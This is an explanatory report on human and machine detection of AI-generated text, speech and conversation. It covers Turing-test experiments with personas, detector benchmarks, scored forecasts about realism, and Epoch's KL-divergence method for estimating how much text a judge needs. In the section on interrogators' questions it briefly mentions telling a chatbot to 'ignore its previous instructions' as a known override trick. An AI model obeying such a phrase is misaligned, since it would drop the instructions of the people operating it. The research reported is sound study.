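A single paragraph may contain nothing that a careful human wouldn't write. When Russell and colleagues' experts wrongly accused a human writer, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the article contained a word like "delve" or "crucial". One such word is poor evidence, but a word, a sentence pattern and a type of ending that recur throughout a book are much better evidence, even though each is innocent on its own. (How quickly such evidence adds up is a mathematical question for a later section.)

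A book also has to remain consistent. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence over long passages. These weaknesses would have shown in a novel, even though GPT-3's 200-word articles passed as human-written.

Longer texts give readers more evidence, but this helps only those who notice it. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites a finding by Ippolito and colleagues that people identify generated text better in longer passages. But when Brown and colleagues repeated their test with articles of about 500 words, accuracy was still 52%. That test used only 12 news stories, and its margin of error spans 48% to 57%. In the Reddit experiment, people did best with threads of eight comments and fell back toward chance at 16, possibly because they got tired. Most of the differences between lengths were not statistically significant.

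None of these experiments used whole books, and evidence from the market is hard to interpret. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined Amazon reviews that accused books of being generated, but did not establish how often the accusations were right. Holloway, in *News Summary*, mentions Tuhin Chakrabarty's study of more than 14,000 self-published titles, which found that books with signs of AI generation sold less well. Buyers may have recognized the style, or the books may have been worse or had less marketing.

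An experienced reader is therefore more likely to recognize a generated book than a generated paragraph, but this is inferred from shorter texts and assumes that nobody edits the book. An author who knows a model's typical patterns could remove many of them, and would need to fix only those that recur often enough for readers to notice.

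## Live conversation, typed and spoken

Typed conversation with a machine became indistinguishable from conversation with a person in 2025, at least in short chats with ordinary judges. This is a harder test than judging a fixed text, because the judge can ask about anything, follow up a vague answer or type nonsense to see the reply. The machine's success depended mostly on a written instruction it was given. Spoken conversation was still far from indistinguishable that year.

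### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

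In what most researchers now call the standard Turing test, an interrogator chats with one person and one machine, both trying to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators pick the person no more than half the time. This is a paired test, so the formula in the first section converts the interrogators' accuracy into d′. Some researchers use a simpler two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and says whether it is human. *Who are you?* (2026) describes one such game, in which over 1.5 million people had two-minute chats. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a machine.

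Being able to ask questions can make a judge much harder to fool. If a machine is recognizable as a machine on only 2% of topics, a reader who sees it discuss ten random topics has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them. An interrogator who knows which topics those are needs only one question, but interrogators who don't know gain much less from being able to ask.

### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

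Early chatbots played characters who had an excuse for odd answers. ELIZA, a 1966 program, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and slotting them into stock replies. PARRY, from 1972, imitated a paranoid patient, and physicians who read transcripts struggled to tell it from a person.

In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) recounts two objections by the philosopher Jack Copeland. First, the organizers took their pass mark from a prediction Turing made about future machines, not from the rules of his test. Second, the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges may have forgiven its poor conversation. A fairer test would have compared it with a real 13-year-old Ukrainian.

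### The same model with and without a persona

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the experiment that most people cite when they say machines have passed the Turing test. Jones and Bergen first released the results in 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates, aged 21 on average, and 158 online workers, aged 39 on average. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human whom another participant questioned. The interrogator saw the conversations with the human and the machine side by side and had up to five minutes. A typical conversation had only eight messages.

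Some of the language models received a minimal instruction saying that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine as the human, over 1,023 games. The d′ values are calculated from the combined results.

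| Machine | Persona? | Undergraduates | Online workers | All | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.9 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.2 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.1 |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could catch a weak machine, and they usually did. Some of those who chose ELIZA as the human thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic.

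With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the people it was compared with, which is the same hyperrealism found with StyleGAN2's White faces. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that such a large difference could count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that real people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine can seem more human than most of them. They also suggest that the human participants might have done as well if someone had told them to play a 19-year-old who uses slang.

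LLaMa's near-chance 56% averages two different results. Undergraduates chose it as the human slightly less than half the time, and online workers significantly more than half. The undergraduates did better against every machine, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life.

### Whether the persona fixed a last flaw

Adding a persona took GPT-4.5 from failing to passing without the need for a new model. The persona changed its d′ by 1.4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both without a persona, differed by only 0.6. This is roughly what we would expect if a single flaw had been holding GPT-4.5 back.

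But the persona changed the machine's apparent age, personality, interests and vocabulary at once, and Jones and Bergen didn't test these separately. Removing the last flaw also wouldn't fully explain the 73% score, because it should only leave interrogators guessing, at 50%. The machine must also have done something they took as a sign of a real person.

Temtsin and colleagues think such personas strongly resemble Eugene Goostman. Like Goostman, a bored teenager who writes in slang has an excuse for short, careless answers. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. This argument works well for the undergraduates, who were about the same age as the persona, but less well for the online workers, who were on average twice as old.

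Earlier tests by Jones and Bergen, summarized by Temtsin and colleagues, suggest that models had been able to do this for some time. In 2023, all four of their chatbots based on GPT-3.5 did worse than ELIZA. In 2024, they gave GPT-3.5 a persona much like the later one, and judges in a two-party test took it for human 50% of the time, compared with 67% for real people, so its d′ was about 0.4. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but better instructions evidently accounted for much of the improvement.

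The persona therefore seems to have brought out an ability the models already had. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned Turing test to a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed playing a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and avoids lists and balanced arguments. The researchers used this prompt in 36 games of a three-party test in Finnish, and judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The researchers had expected the model to fail because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English.

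The test was small. Excluding undecided games, the plausible range for accuracy is about 34% to 69%, so d′ could be as high as 0.7. The researchers also helped the model by telling it to match the length of the human's answer. They didn't test it without the prompt, so the result doesn't show how much the persona contributed.

### Longer conversations

Five minutes may be too short to catch a good imitation. Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 205 online workers and a fixed time of 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa and ELIZA had each scored about ten points higher with online workers in the five-minute test. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, though neither drop is statistically significant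 on its own.

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but participants spent part of that time answering someone else's questions, and half of them asked five or fewer of their own. The 15-minute conversations therefore involved more questioning, even though they took less time.

Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got the opposite result. They tested GPT-4-Turbo in 37 three-party games, and all but one of the interrogators identified it. The model was older, but its instructions may also have made it easier to identify. The researchers told it to use formal language and make frequent grammatical errors, which is a strange combination for a student having a chat.

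### What interrogators ask

Most interrogators made little use of their freedom to ask anything. About 61% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games involved small talk, and only 12% involved questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, a common trick for making chatbots misbehave. Few people tried either, and it isn't clear whether these tactics work or whether better interrogators happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about these subjects.

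Judges with outdated beliefs about machines can do worse than judges with none. In 23 of the Finnish exchanges, judges cited colloquial language as proof that an answer came from a person. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the other six. Judges who probed for the known limits of language models did better.

None of these experiments recruited people with long practice at detecting chatbots, such as the five freelancers who could identify ChatGPT's articles. Temtsin and colleagues excluded students of computer science and philosophy because Turing said that interrogators shouldn't be experts on machines. In Jones and Bergen's tests, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often did no better. Expertise in the topic of conversation may help more. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the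 slang and facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or training.

The closest thing to a test with technical judges is *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), a small study in which people and language models chatted in groups of four for three minutes, then judged which of the others were human. Thirteen of the 17 people worked or studied in computing. People's accuracy was 72% and the models' was 47%.

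The researchers write that an answer was correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, so a guess would be correct one time in eight. Their other figures make the result look less impressive. People named 66% of the humans, but half of those they named were machines. If 72% is the share of individual participants that people classified correctly, then only about 28% of the participants were human, and someone who called everybody a machine would also have scored 72%. In that case, people mistook about 25% of the machines for humans, which gives a d′ of 1.1.

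The machines in these chats had obvious flaws. They wrote more than three times as many words per message as people, who wrote about five, and they sent more messages. All were fairly small open models, and a stricter instruction or a length limit might have removed both clues.

### Clues that people miss

The persona fooled people, but the machines' messages still differed from human ones. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether various programs could identify the conversation with a human in each of 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

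| Judge | All machines | Models without persona | Models with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPTZero | 89% | Similar accuracy | Similar accuracy |

GPTZero, the commercial detector from the previous section, was far more accurate than the people who had asked the questions, although it could only read the conversations. The persona misled people and Claude, but GPTZero could still detect the models' habits of wording. When the machine was ELIZA, however, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time, while Claude identified it every time. Claude is newer than the models it was judging and may have been trained on their output.

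An experiment with written answers shows how people can lose the clue they rely on while other clues remain. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), judges read a short story and two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model, but couldn't ask anything themselves. When they had to pick the human answer, their d′ was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. When they had to pick the AI answer, it fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5.

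Judges had relied heavily on length to identify GPT-4's answers, which were noticeably longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were much closer in length to human ones. A simple program that compared features such as length, typos and punctuation still separated GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time, down from 98.3% for GPT-4.

### Spoken conversation

In speech, a machine also has to get the voice, timing and emotion right. *Human or Machine?* tested nine systems that hold spoken conversations. Volunteers talked to each system in a recording studio, often after telling it to play a role, such as a friend back from a holiday, and to hide that it was a machine. The researchers discarded recordings in which the system revealed this anyway.

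By September 2025, 397 people had listened to recordings of 20 to 60 seconds and judged whether the second speaker was human. They couldn't ask questions, so the test was easier for the machines than a live conversation. The table shows how often listeners answered "human".

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87% | 70% |
| Nari, reading a script | 38% | – |
| Spark-TTS, reading a script | 26% | 37% |
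| Kimi-K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | – |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | – | 14% |

The researchers use 50% as the pass mark. Compared instead with the 87% for real people in English, the conversational systems had a d′ of 1.6 to 2.6. Even the best system was much further from the threshold than typed conversation was without a persona.

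To find out why, the researchers had 36 graduate students rate the recordings on 18 qualities. The systems came close to people in remembering what the other speaker had said, making sense and pronouncing words correctly. They did badly on rhythm, intonation, stress and vocal emotion, and rarely hesitated or said "um". They also seemed too formal and too quick to agree, thank and apologize.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the ratings were not entirely independent of the researchers' expectations. Three experts who knew which speakers were machines checked the ratings and revised 29% of them, by an average of two points on a five-point scale.

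The recordings labelled "reading a script" in the table are better evidence, because they amount to a component swap. Two speech synthesis programs, Nari and Spark-TTS, read aloud scripts that were either based on real human conversations or written by GPT-4o to sound natural. Listeners still took the second speaker for a machine most of the time, so better wording wasn't enough. But Nari did better than every conversational system in English, and Spark-TTS did the same in Chinese, which suggests that those systems had problems beyond the sound of their voices.

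The swap is also flawed, because both speakers in the scripted recordings were synthetic, while the first speaker in the other recordings was a real person. The second synthetic voice could have made listeners suspicious. The opposite swap, in which an actor speaks a system's replies, would show how well listeners can recognize a system by its wording alone.

The listeners most familiar with AI got 79% of their answers right, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Familiarity made no such difference in Jones and Bergen's typed conversations, possibly because the persona hid the polite, helpful manner that regular users recognize, while the spoken systems kept it.

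### Taking turns

The spoken test left out much of the natural timing of speech, one of the hardest parts of conversation. People often interrupted each other, which many of the systems couldn't do, so the researchers removed many recordings of people talking over each other. They also evened out the pauses between speakers. The systems would probably have been easier to detect with natural timing.

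Newer systems handle timing much better. Many are "full-duplex", meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. In *SPEARBench* (2026), an automatic benchmark, most of the recent full-duplex models scored about as well as people on turn timing, or slightly better. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) describes a Hindi system that stops talking 96% of the time when the user interrupts. Listeners rated its naturalness at 4.10, against 4.55 for human speech, and judged two thirds of paired comparisons a tie.

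Neither result comes from asking people whether they were talking to a machine. The 2025 listeners heard less than a minute of someone else's conversation, so they could not interrupt, change the subject or ask a speaker to sing, as a suspicious person on a phone call can.

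## Dated predictions and how they turned out

Conversation was the first of these abilities to have a dated prediction. In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Scoring such a prediction requires a date, a standard, and a later test that resembles the standard, and many predictions about realism lack at least one of these.

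### Turing's 70 percent

Turing's standard is looser than indistinguishability. Interrogators who pick the human from a pair 70% of the time (a d′ of about 0.7) can still tell the two apart fairly often.

Jones and Bergen's five-minute test is the closest match to Turing's prediction. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the machine 64% of the time when it had no persona and 27% of the time when it had one, so it met Turing's standard either way. GPT-3.5 with a persona had probably met it in 2024, roughly 24 years later than Turing predicted. Assuming half of the partners in that year's two-party test were people, the judges were right about 59% of the time.

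ELIZA, a program written in 1966, also came close to Turing's standard. Online workers in the five-minute test correctly identified it as a machine only 73% of the time. If the interrogators had been slightly worse, someone could have claimed that ELIZA fulfilled Turing's prediction 34 years before his deadline.

Turing expected that a machine that could win his imitation game would have about a billion bits of storage. Ordinary personal computers had that much by 2000, so he was right about the hardware, but nobody yet knew how to write the program.

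### One test, several finish lines

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges question the computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

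Even a perfect imitation would pass the ranking test only 56% of the time if the judges couldn't tell the computer from the people and ranked everyone at random. The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. On the ranking test alone, a perfect imitation would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, but all three only 18%.

The bet's strictness has mattered once, in 2014, when Eugene Goostman's makers claimed the chatbot had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found it lacking and posted a transcript to show why. He expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed.

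People forecast future events on the site Metaculus, which later settles each question by written criteria. In October 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet. Those answering *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) gave a median date of May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

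The second test is easier to pass than it sounds. The human participants are supposed to help the judges catch the machine, but the machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the people. With five people, it only has to beat the least convincing one. The table uses the bell curves from the first section to show how detectable a machine could be and still have an even chance of passing.

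| Test | d′ at which a machine just passes | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's prediction | 0.7 | About 2000 |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | 1.15 | May 2029 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | About 0 | 85% chance by the end of 2029 |

With a d′ of 1.15, judges would pick the human from a pair 79% of the time. The same machine would probably have a higher d′ after hours with informed judges than after five minutes of small talk, so a test with a loose pass mark isn't necessarily easy. But it is odd that forecasters were more confident about the bet, which requires the machine to be almost undetectable. They may have paid more attention to the questions' titles than to the rules.

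Some forecasting questions never get an answer. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* depended on the judges of a chatbot contest that has since lapsed. The median prediction of its five forecasters was July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

### Counting polygons

Computer graphics researchers have often predicted how much computation realism requires, with the date depending on how quickly hardware improves. Alvy Ray Smith, who co-founded Pixar, liked to say that reality begins at 80 million polygons per picture. This estimate includes no date and doesn't specify who would judge whether a picture looks real. It also assumes that rendered pictures look fake because they lack detail, but the digital actors of the 2000s often looked fake because of their skin or movement.

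In 2009, Tim Sweeney, the founder of Epic Games, estimated that games needed about a thousand times more computing power to draw film-quality static scenes in real time, and he expected this to take 10 to 15 years. He thought believable human behavior was a separate problem that faster hardware wouldn't solve.

The fastest consumer graphics cards became only about eighty times faster at arithmetic between 2009 and 2022. If any game scene could pass for film footage by 2024, its programmers must have used much less computing power than Sweeney thought necessary. But his prediction can't be scored because he didn't specify a test or who would judge it.

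### Perfect deepfakes within months

Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who made deepfakes himself, changed his forecast within two days in September 2019. He told an MIT conference on a Wednesday that easy-to-use software for making deepfakes that the naked eye couldn't detect was two to three years away, Futurism reports. That Friday he told CNBC that "perfectly real" deepfakes were six to twelve months away. His institute repeated this forecast in *Half A Year to a Year Away From 'Perfectly Real' Deepfakes* (2019). He said that recent developments, including the popular Chinese face-swapping app Zao, had led him to "recalibrate", according to Business Insider.

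The standard had also changed by early October, when Li told WBUR (2019) about fakes that even the best possible algorithm couldn't distinguish from real video.

The face swaps from 2020 that Shykula and colleagues later showed to students are a reasonable test of the naked-eye version of Li's prediction. The students' d′ was about 0.6, so Li was too early, but not by a wide margin for short, silent clips. The fakes came from a research collection and may not have been the best available in 2020. Li was much further off by the algorithm standard, since software still did fairly well in 2026 on the clips that fooled people completely.

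### What AI researchers expected

The best collection of dated predictions comes from AI Impacts, which has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, in which 352 researchers responded in 2016. AI Impacts put each of the 32 milestones to a few dozen of them, chosen at random.

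Two of the milestones concern indistinguishability. For speech, a program must read a passage aloud in a way that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". For music, it must produce a song "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", such as one that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift". Another milestone, a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", concerns popularity.

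The researchers predicted when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be feasible before anyone has demonstrated it, so it is hard to establish when it became feasible.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues summarized the answers by pooling everyone's probabilities into one forecast and taking the year when it reached 50%. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, used the median of the individual answers, which allows a direct comparison with 2022.

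| Milestone | 2016, pooled | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice actor | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Song by a known artist | 2027 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Top 40 song | 2027 | 2026 | 2029 |

A different team surveyed researchers in 2019 and found that forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Their pooled forecast gave the artist's song at least an even chance by 2028. The average predicted wait, with extreme answers trimmed, was shorter than in 2022 by 1.9 years for the voice actor, 2.4 for the artist's song and 2.6 for the Top 40 song, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

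In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare forecasts for 18 milestones with those made in 2016 and find that 15 had moved later. There was another round of forecasts in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon".

### When the voice actor lost

A February 2023 blog post from the research group Rethink Priorities, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that no publicly known system had reached the speech milestone. Two years later, Varadhan and colleagues found that listeners mistook two commercial synthetic voices for human about as often as they correctly identified professional voice actors as human. On a generous reading, synthetic speech reached the milestone by 2025, the year given by the pooled 2016 forecast.

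A stricter reader could object that those listeners were ordinary native speakers hearing short clips, while the milestone requires an expert listener and a written passage, which could be several minutes long and contain names or abbreviations that synthetic voices get wrong. The closest test to that is by Baroudi and colleagues, whose three professional annotators still preferred the real recording in most rounds in 2026. But they were judging an open system's copies of noisy meeting recordings, which are unlike a voice actor's work.

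If 2025 is right, the median answer in 2022 was about two years too late, and respondents had done slightly better six years earlier.

### Songs

The music milestone is harder to score. In October 2025, the polling firm Ipsos played two AI-generated tracks and one human-made track to 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer (2025). Deezer announced that 97% of people couldn't tell the difference.

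That figure is too high to come from ordinary guessing. If passing meant classifying all three tracks correctly, coin tosses would have produced a failure rate of only 87.5%. Listeners probably leaned toward one answer. If they called each track AI-generated 19% of the time, regardless of its source, 97% would fail and d′ would be zero. But 97% would also fail if they correctly labeled 18% of the generated tracks and mislabeled only 3% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of 1. The figure is consistent with both an inability to hear the difference and a fairly good ability combined with a reluctance to say "AI".

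TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three music samples were rock, and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. We can learn little from a single track that old about how generated music compares with a new song.

*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a better-designed experiment, a blind test in which listeners heard one human-made song and one AI song and had to tell them apart. They did so more reliably when the two songs were similar. This is evidence against counting the artist milestone as met, because an imitation Taylor Swift song would be very similar to a real one. Neither experiment tested imitations of a particular artist, so the milestone remains open.

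AI-generated songs have topped two Billboard charts, both much smaller than the main US singles chart. "Walk My Walk", by an entirely AI-made act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on the country digital song chart in November 2025, according to DW. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that an AI-generated track reached number one on the Afrobeats chart in May 2026, and that automated streaming contributed unusually heavily to both successes. Deezer estimates that up to 70% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks on its service are fraudulent. Reaching a chart through bots doesn't show that a song was good enough to get there, and a song that is good enough can still fail for lack of a famous singer or a marketing budget.

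### Ten years, then five

The 2016 forecast for speech may have been right only because ten years was a common answer. The median forecast was ten years for the voice-actor milestone, but also for both song milestones, a robot that could outrun people over five kilometers, and a machine that could assemble any LEGO set. The Rethink Priorities post lists a median of exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. In 2022, 16 of the 32 had a median of 2027, five years away. One of those 16 was playing poker well enough to win the World Series, a milestone Alexander thinks AI reached in 2019.

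Alexander suggests that respondents partly chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, whatever the current year. If they had done only that, every predicted date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The typical date moved three years later, and the speech date only one. Researchers may have had a real view about speech, or they may just have switched from ten years to five, both round numbers that people give for something that sounds difficult but possible.

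The wording of a question also affects the answer. Respondents asked when the chance of a Top 40 song would reach 50% said in ten years, but those asked for the chance within ten years said only 27.5%. The two versions agreed for the speech milestone, which slightly supports that forecast.

There is some evidence that the 2016 group knew which milestones would come first. The Rethink Priorities post calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their forecasts. This is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31. The 2022 group did worse. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their predicted order of milestones and the actual order.

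### Kinds of error

| Prediction | Predicted date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 70% after five minutes | About 2000 | Too early by about 24 years |
| Li, "perfectly real" deepfakes | 2020 | Too early |
| Voice actor, 2016 survey | 2025 or 2026 | About right, possibly by luck |
| Voice actor, 2022 survey | 2027 | Too late by about two years |
| Song by a known artist, all rounds | 2026 to 2028 | Open, no suitable test |
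| Kurzweil, two-hour Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Sweeney, film-quality static scenes | 2019 to 2024 | Unresolvable as worded |
| Loebner silver medal | 2031 | Unresolvable, contest lapsed |

The two forecasts whose dates were clearly too early came from individuals. Li was reacting to an app that had just become popular, and impressive new software may make the remaining work look smaller than it is. If Alexander is right, the survey's dates were too late because respondents keep placing milestones a similar number of years away, and so always give too late a date for anything about to happen. ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

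The date of the speech milestone is still arguable because its definition specifies the judge but not the length of the test or the pass mark.

### Predictions nobody remembers

Famous predictions are a biased sample. Li's forecast attracted reporters because it was alarming and the deadline was close. A colleague who predicted at the same conference that convincing deepfake video would take until 2027 would probably not have been on television two days later, so the record probably contains too many forecasts that were too early. Hindsight biases the record further, because people repeat the predictions that came true impressively or failed absurdly.

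Surveys largely avoid this problem, because the organizers choose the milestones in advance and publish all the answers. But the timing of the scoring can still create a bias. Alexander reports that nine of the milestones in the 2022 survey arrived earlier than predicted and none arrived later. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date was 2024, so none of them could have been late yet. (His finding that eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range is much stronger evidence that they were too cautious.)

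The 2016 round is a fairer test because some of its dates had passed before anyone scored it. The Rethink Priorities post estimated that respondents had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be met by February 2023, and it counted ten that had been. Only the voice-actor and artist's-song milestones depend on whether people can tell a machine's work from a human's, and neither was among the ten.

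## Forecasting from the statistics of model output

Most of the forecasts in the previous section were informed guesses. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) instead tries to calculate a date for transformative AI from how closely a language model's statistics match those of human writing. Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu both worked, calls this method the Direct Approach. One step is to estimate how much of a model's writing a judge would have to read before recognizing it as a machine's.

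### Adding up the evidence

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. An ideal judge would know these probabilities and how likely a human writer would be to use each token. The judge starts with even odds that a person wrote the text. If a person is twice as likely as the model to use the next token, those odds double. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the judge can keep a running total of the evidence in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 nats.

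Most tokens are about equally likely from either source and add almost nothing, and some point the wrong way. Statisticians call the average gain per token the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a person writes token x with probability p(x) and the model writes it with probability q(x), then for human text

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

D is zero only if the model's probabilities match the human ones exactly. The length of text the judge needs is roughly

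tokens needed = evidence required / D.

Suppose D is 0.01 nats per token and the judge wants odds of 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. That takes ln 19, or 2.94 nats, so the judge needs about 294 tokens, or 220 words. (Barnett and Besiroglu use a slightly more exact formula, which allows for the times the judge reaches the wrong verdict. It gives about 265.)

### Human judges

People don't know the probability of every token, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence by a human slowdown factor. In the example, a judge with a factor of ten would need about 2,940 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of tokens a given judge needs to reliably distinguish its output from a human expert's. In chess, where each move counts as a token, a program with a k-performance of 250 would be very hard to recognize from one game, because nearly all games are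 shorter than 250 moves.

The table shows how evidence builds up with length when D is 0.01.

| Text | Tokens | Typical odds, ideal judge | Typical odds, slowdown of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 100 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| News article of 200 words | 270 | 15 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Average scientific paper | 5,600 | Over 10²⁴ to 1 | 270 to 1 |
| Book | 100,000 | Certain | Certain |

A judge who can do little better than guess whether a model wrote a single paragraph can still be sure about a book by the same model, as long as the judge keeps track of all the evidence.

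The slowdown factor is the weakest part of this model of a judge. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, points out that people who knew they were updating too slowly could update faster. Sempere suspects that judges also misread some evidence as pointing the opposite way. Barnett and Besiroglu offer an alternative in which judges notice only a fraction of the evidence, and they treat it as interchangeable with slow updating because both reduce the average evidence equally.

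But the two versions predict different test results. A judge who divides all the evidence by ten is underconfident but leans the right way as often as the ideal judge, while a judge who notices only one token in ten loses information. If the evidence comes in many small pieces, d′ for a text of n tokens is about √(2nD). For the 270-token article, d′ is 2.3 for both the ideal judge and the underconfident one, but only 0.7 for the judge who notices a tenth of the tokens. So only the second version can explain why people fail detection tests.

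Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They would be rewarded for being quick and for being right about 90% of the time. Dividing the number of words they needed by the number an ideal judge would need would give the factor. Repeating this with different models would show whether the factor is constant, as the method assumes.

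### From computing power to length

During training, a model learns to predict the next token of real text. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability), taken over the tokens that actually came next. The loss splits into two parts:

loss = entropy of human text + D.

The entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model, since people can continue a sentence in many ways.

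Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers build larger models and train them on more text. Barnett and Besiroglu use one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β,

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. They treat E as the entropy of human text and the rest as D.

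With the constants that Epoch AI lists, D shrinks in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.15, provided developers balance model size and training text optimally. Ten times as much computing power therefore lengthens the passage that can pass as human by only about 42%. Doubling the length takes about 90 times as much computing power, and making it ten times longer takes about three million times as much.

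The output of DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, diverges from human text by about 0.23 nats per token. An ideal judge would need about 13 tokens to reach odds of 19 to 1 that the model wrote the text. A judge with a slowdown factor of 53, Epoch AI's median guess, would need about 690. Keeping that judge from reaching those odds over the length of an average scientific paper would take over half a million times Chinchilla's training computation.

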